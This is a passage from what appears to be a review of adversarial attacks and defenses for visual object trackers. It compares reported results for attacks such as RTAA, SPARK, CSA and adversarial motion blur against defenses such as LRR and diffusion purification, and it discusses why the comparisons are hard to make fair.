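The two attacks were about equally strong on VOT2019, which may help explain why their results differed on OTB100 and UAV123. The VOT2019 metric, EAO, mainly reflects how soon the tracker loses the object, while precision on the other two benchmarks also gives credit for finding it again. The attack run by Chen and colleagues may have made the tracker lose the object just as quickly but failed to stop it from recovering. RTAA can even push a tracker that has lost the object back toward it, and small differences in implementation could determine whether that happens. Reporting how many frames passed before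 the first loss, and how often the tracker recovered, would test this explanation.

The other attacks vary less. Under SPARK and the IoU Attack, the undefended tracker's precision on OTB100 was about 12 points higher in the tests by Chen and colleagues than in those by Jia and colleagues. Under CSA, the two scores were within two points of each other. CSA is the only one of the four attacks that comes as an already trained network, so testers have few settings to choose. The other three search for a new perturbation on each frame, so their strength depends on step sizes, thresholds and stopping rules.

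The size of SPARK's perturbations is also unclear, because the LRR appendix gives the maximum as 0.3 without a scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows changes of 76 levels, which would be easy to see. On a scale of 0 to 255, it allows less than a third of a level, which would be lost when the image was saved.

A defended score therefore means little without the undefended score under the same attack. LRR faced a much weaker version of RTAA than gradient subtraction did, so their precision scores of 86.9% and 53.5% don't show which defense is better. Subtracting the undefended scores doesn't correct for this difference, because a stronger attack can be harder to undo. Only tests with the same attack code and settings allow a direct comparison, as when Chen and colleagues ran both defenses themselves.

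Researchers can share a fixed set of attacked images for classifiers, but this doesn't work well for trackers. The attacker perturbs the search region, whose position depends on the tracker's earlier predictions, and a defense changes those predictions. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is a single pattern that anyone can add to any frame, so it would make a useful, though weak, common reference.

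### Attacks that are not small noise

An informed attacker may also change pixels by more than a few levels. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that blurs frames as if the object or camera had moved during the exposure, using the motion that most disrupts tracking. Blur is common in real video, so a viewer has little reason to suspect an attack.

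In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, this attack lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 by 0.312 and its precision by 0.417. These drops are larger than SPARK's (0.223 and 0.333) and close to but below CSA's. There are no published results for any tracker defense discussed here, including LRR, against this attack.

The pixel changes can be large. If a sharp edge between values of 50 and 150 smears across five pixels, the four pixels nearest the edge change by 20, 40, 40 and 20 levels, while RTAA's limit is 10. AADN was trained on changes of a few levels, and LRR on perturbations from FGSM, so nothing in their training required them to sharpen edges. Smoothing filters would blur the image further.

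Diffusion purification also relies on perturbations being small, because the noise it adds has to mask them. Enough noise to mask an 8-level change in pixel values can't mask a smear that covers half the object. A visible patch, or a printed umbrella like FlyTrap's, is hard to mask for the same reason, and the purifier may also preserve it as a normal part of the scene.
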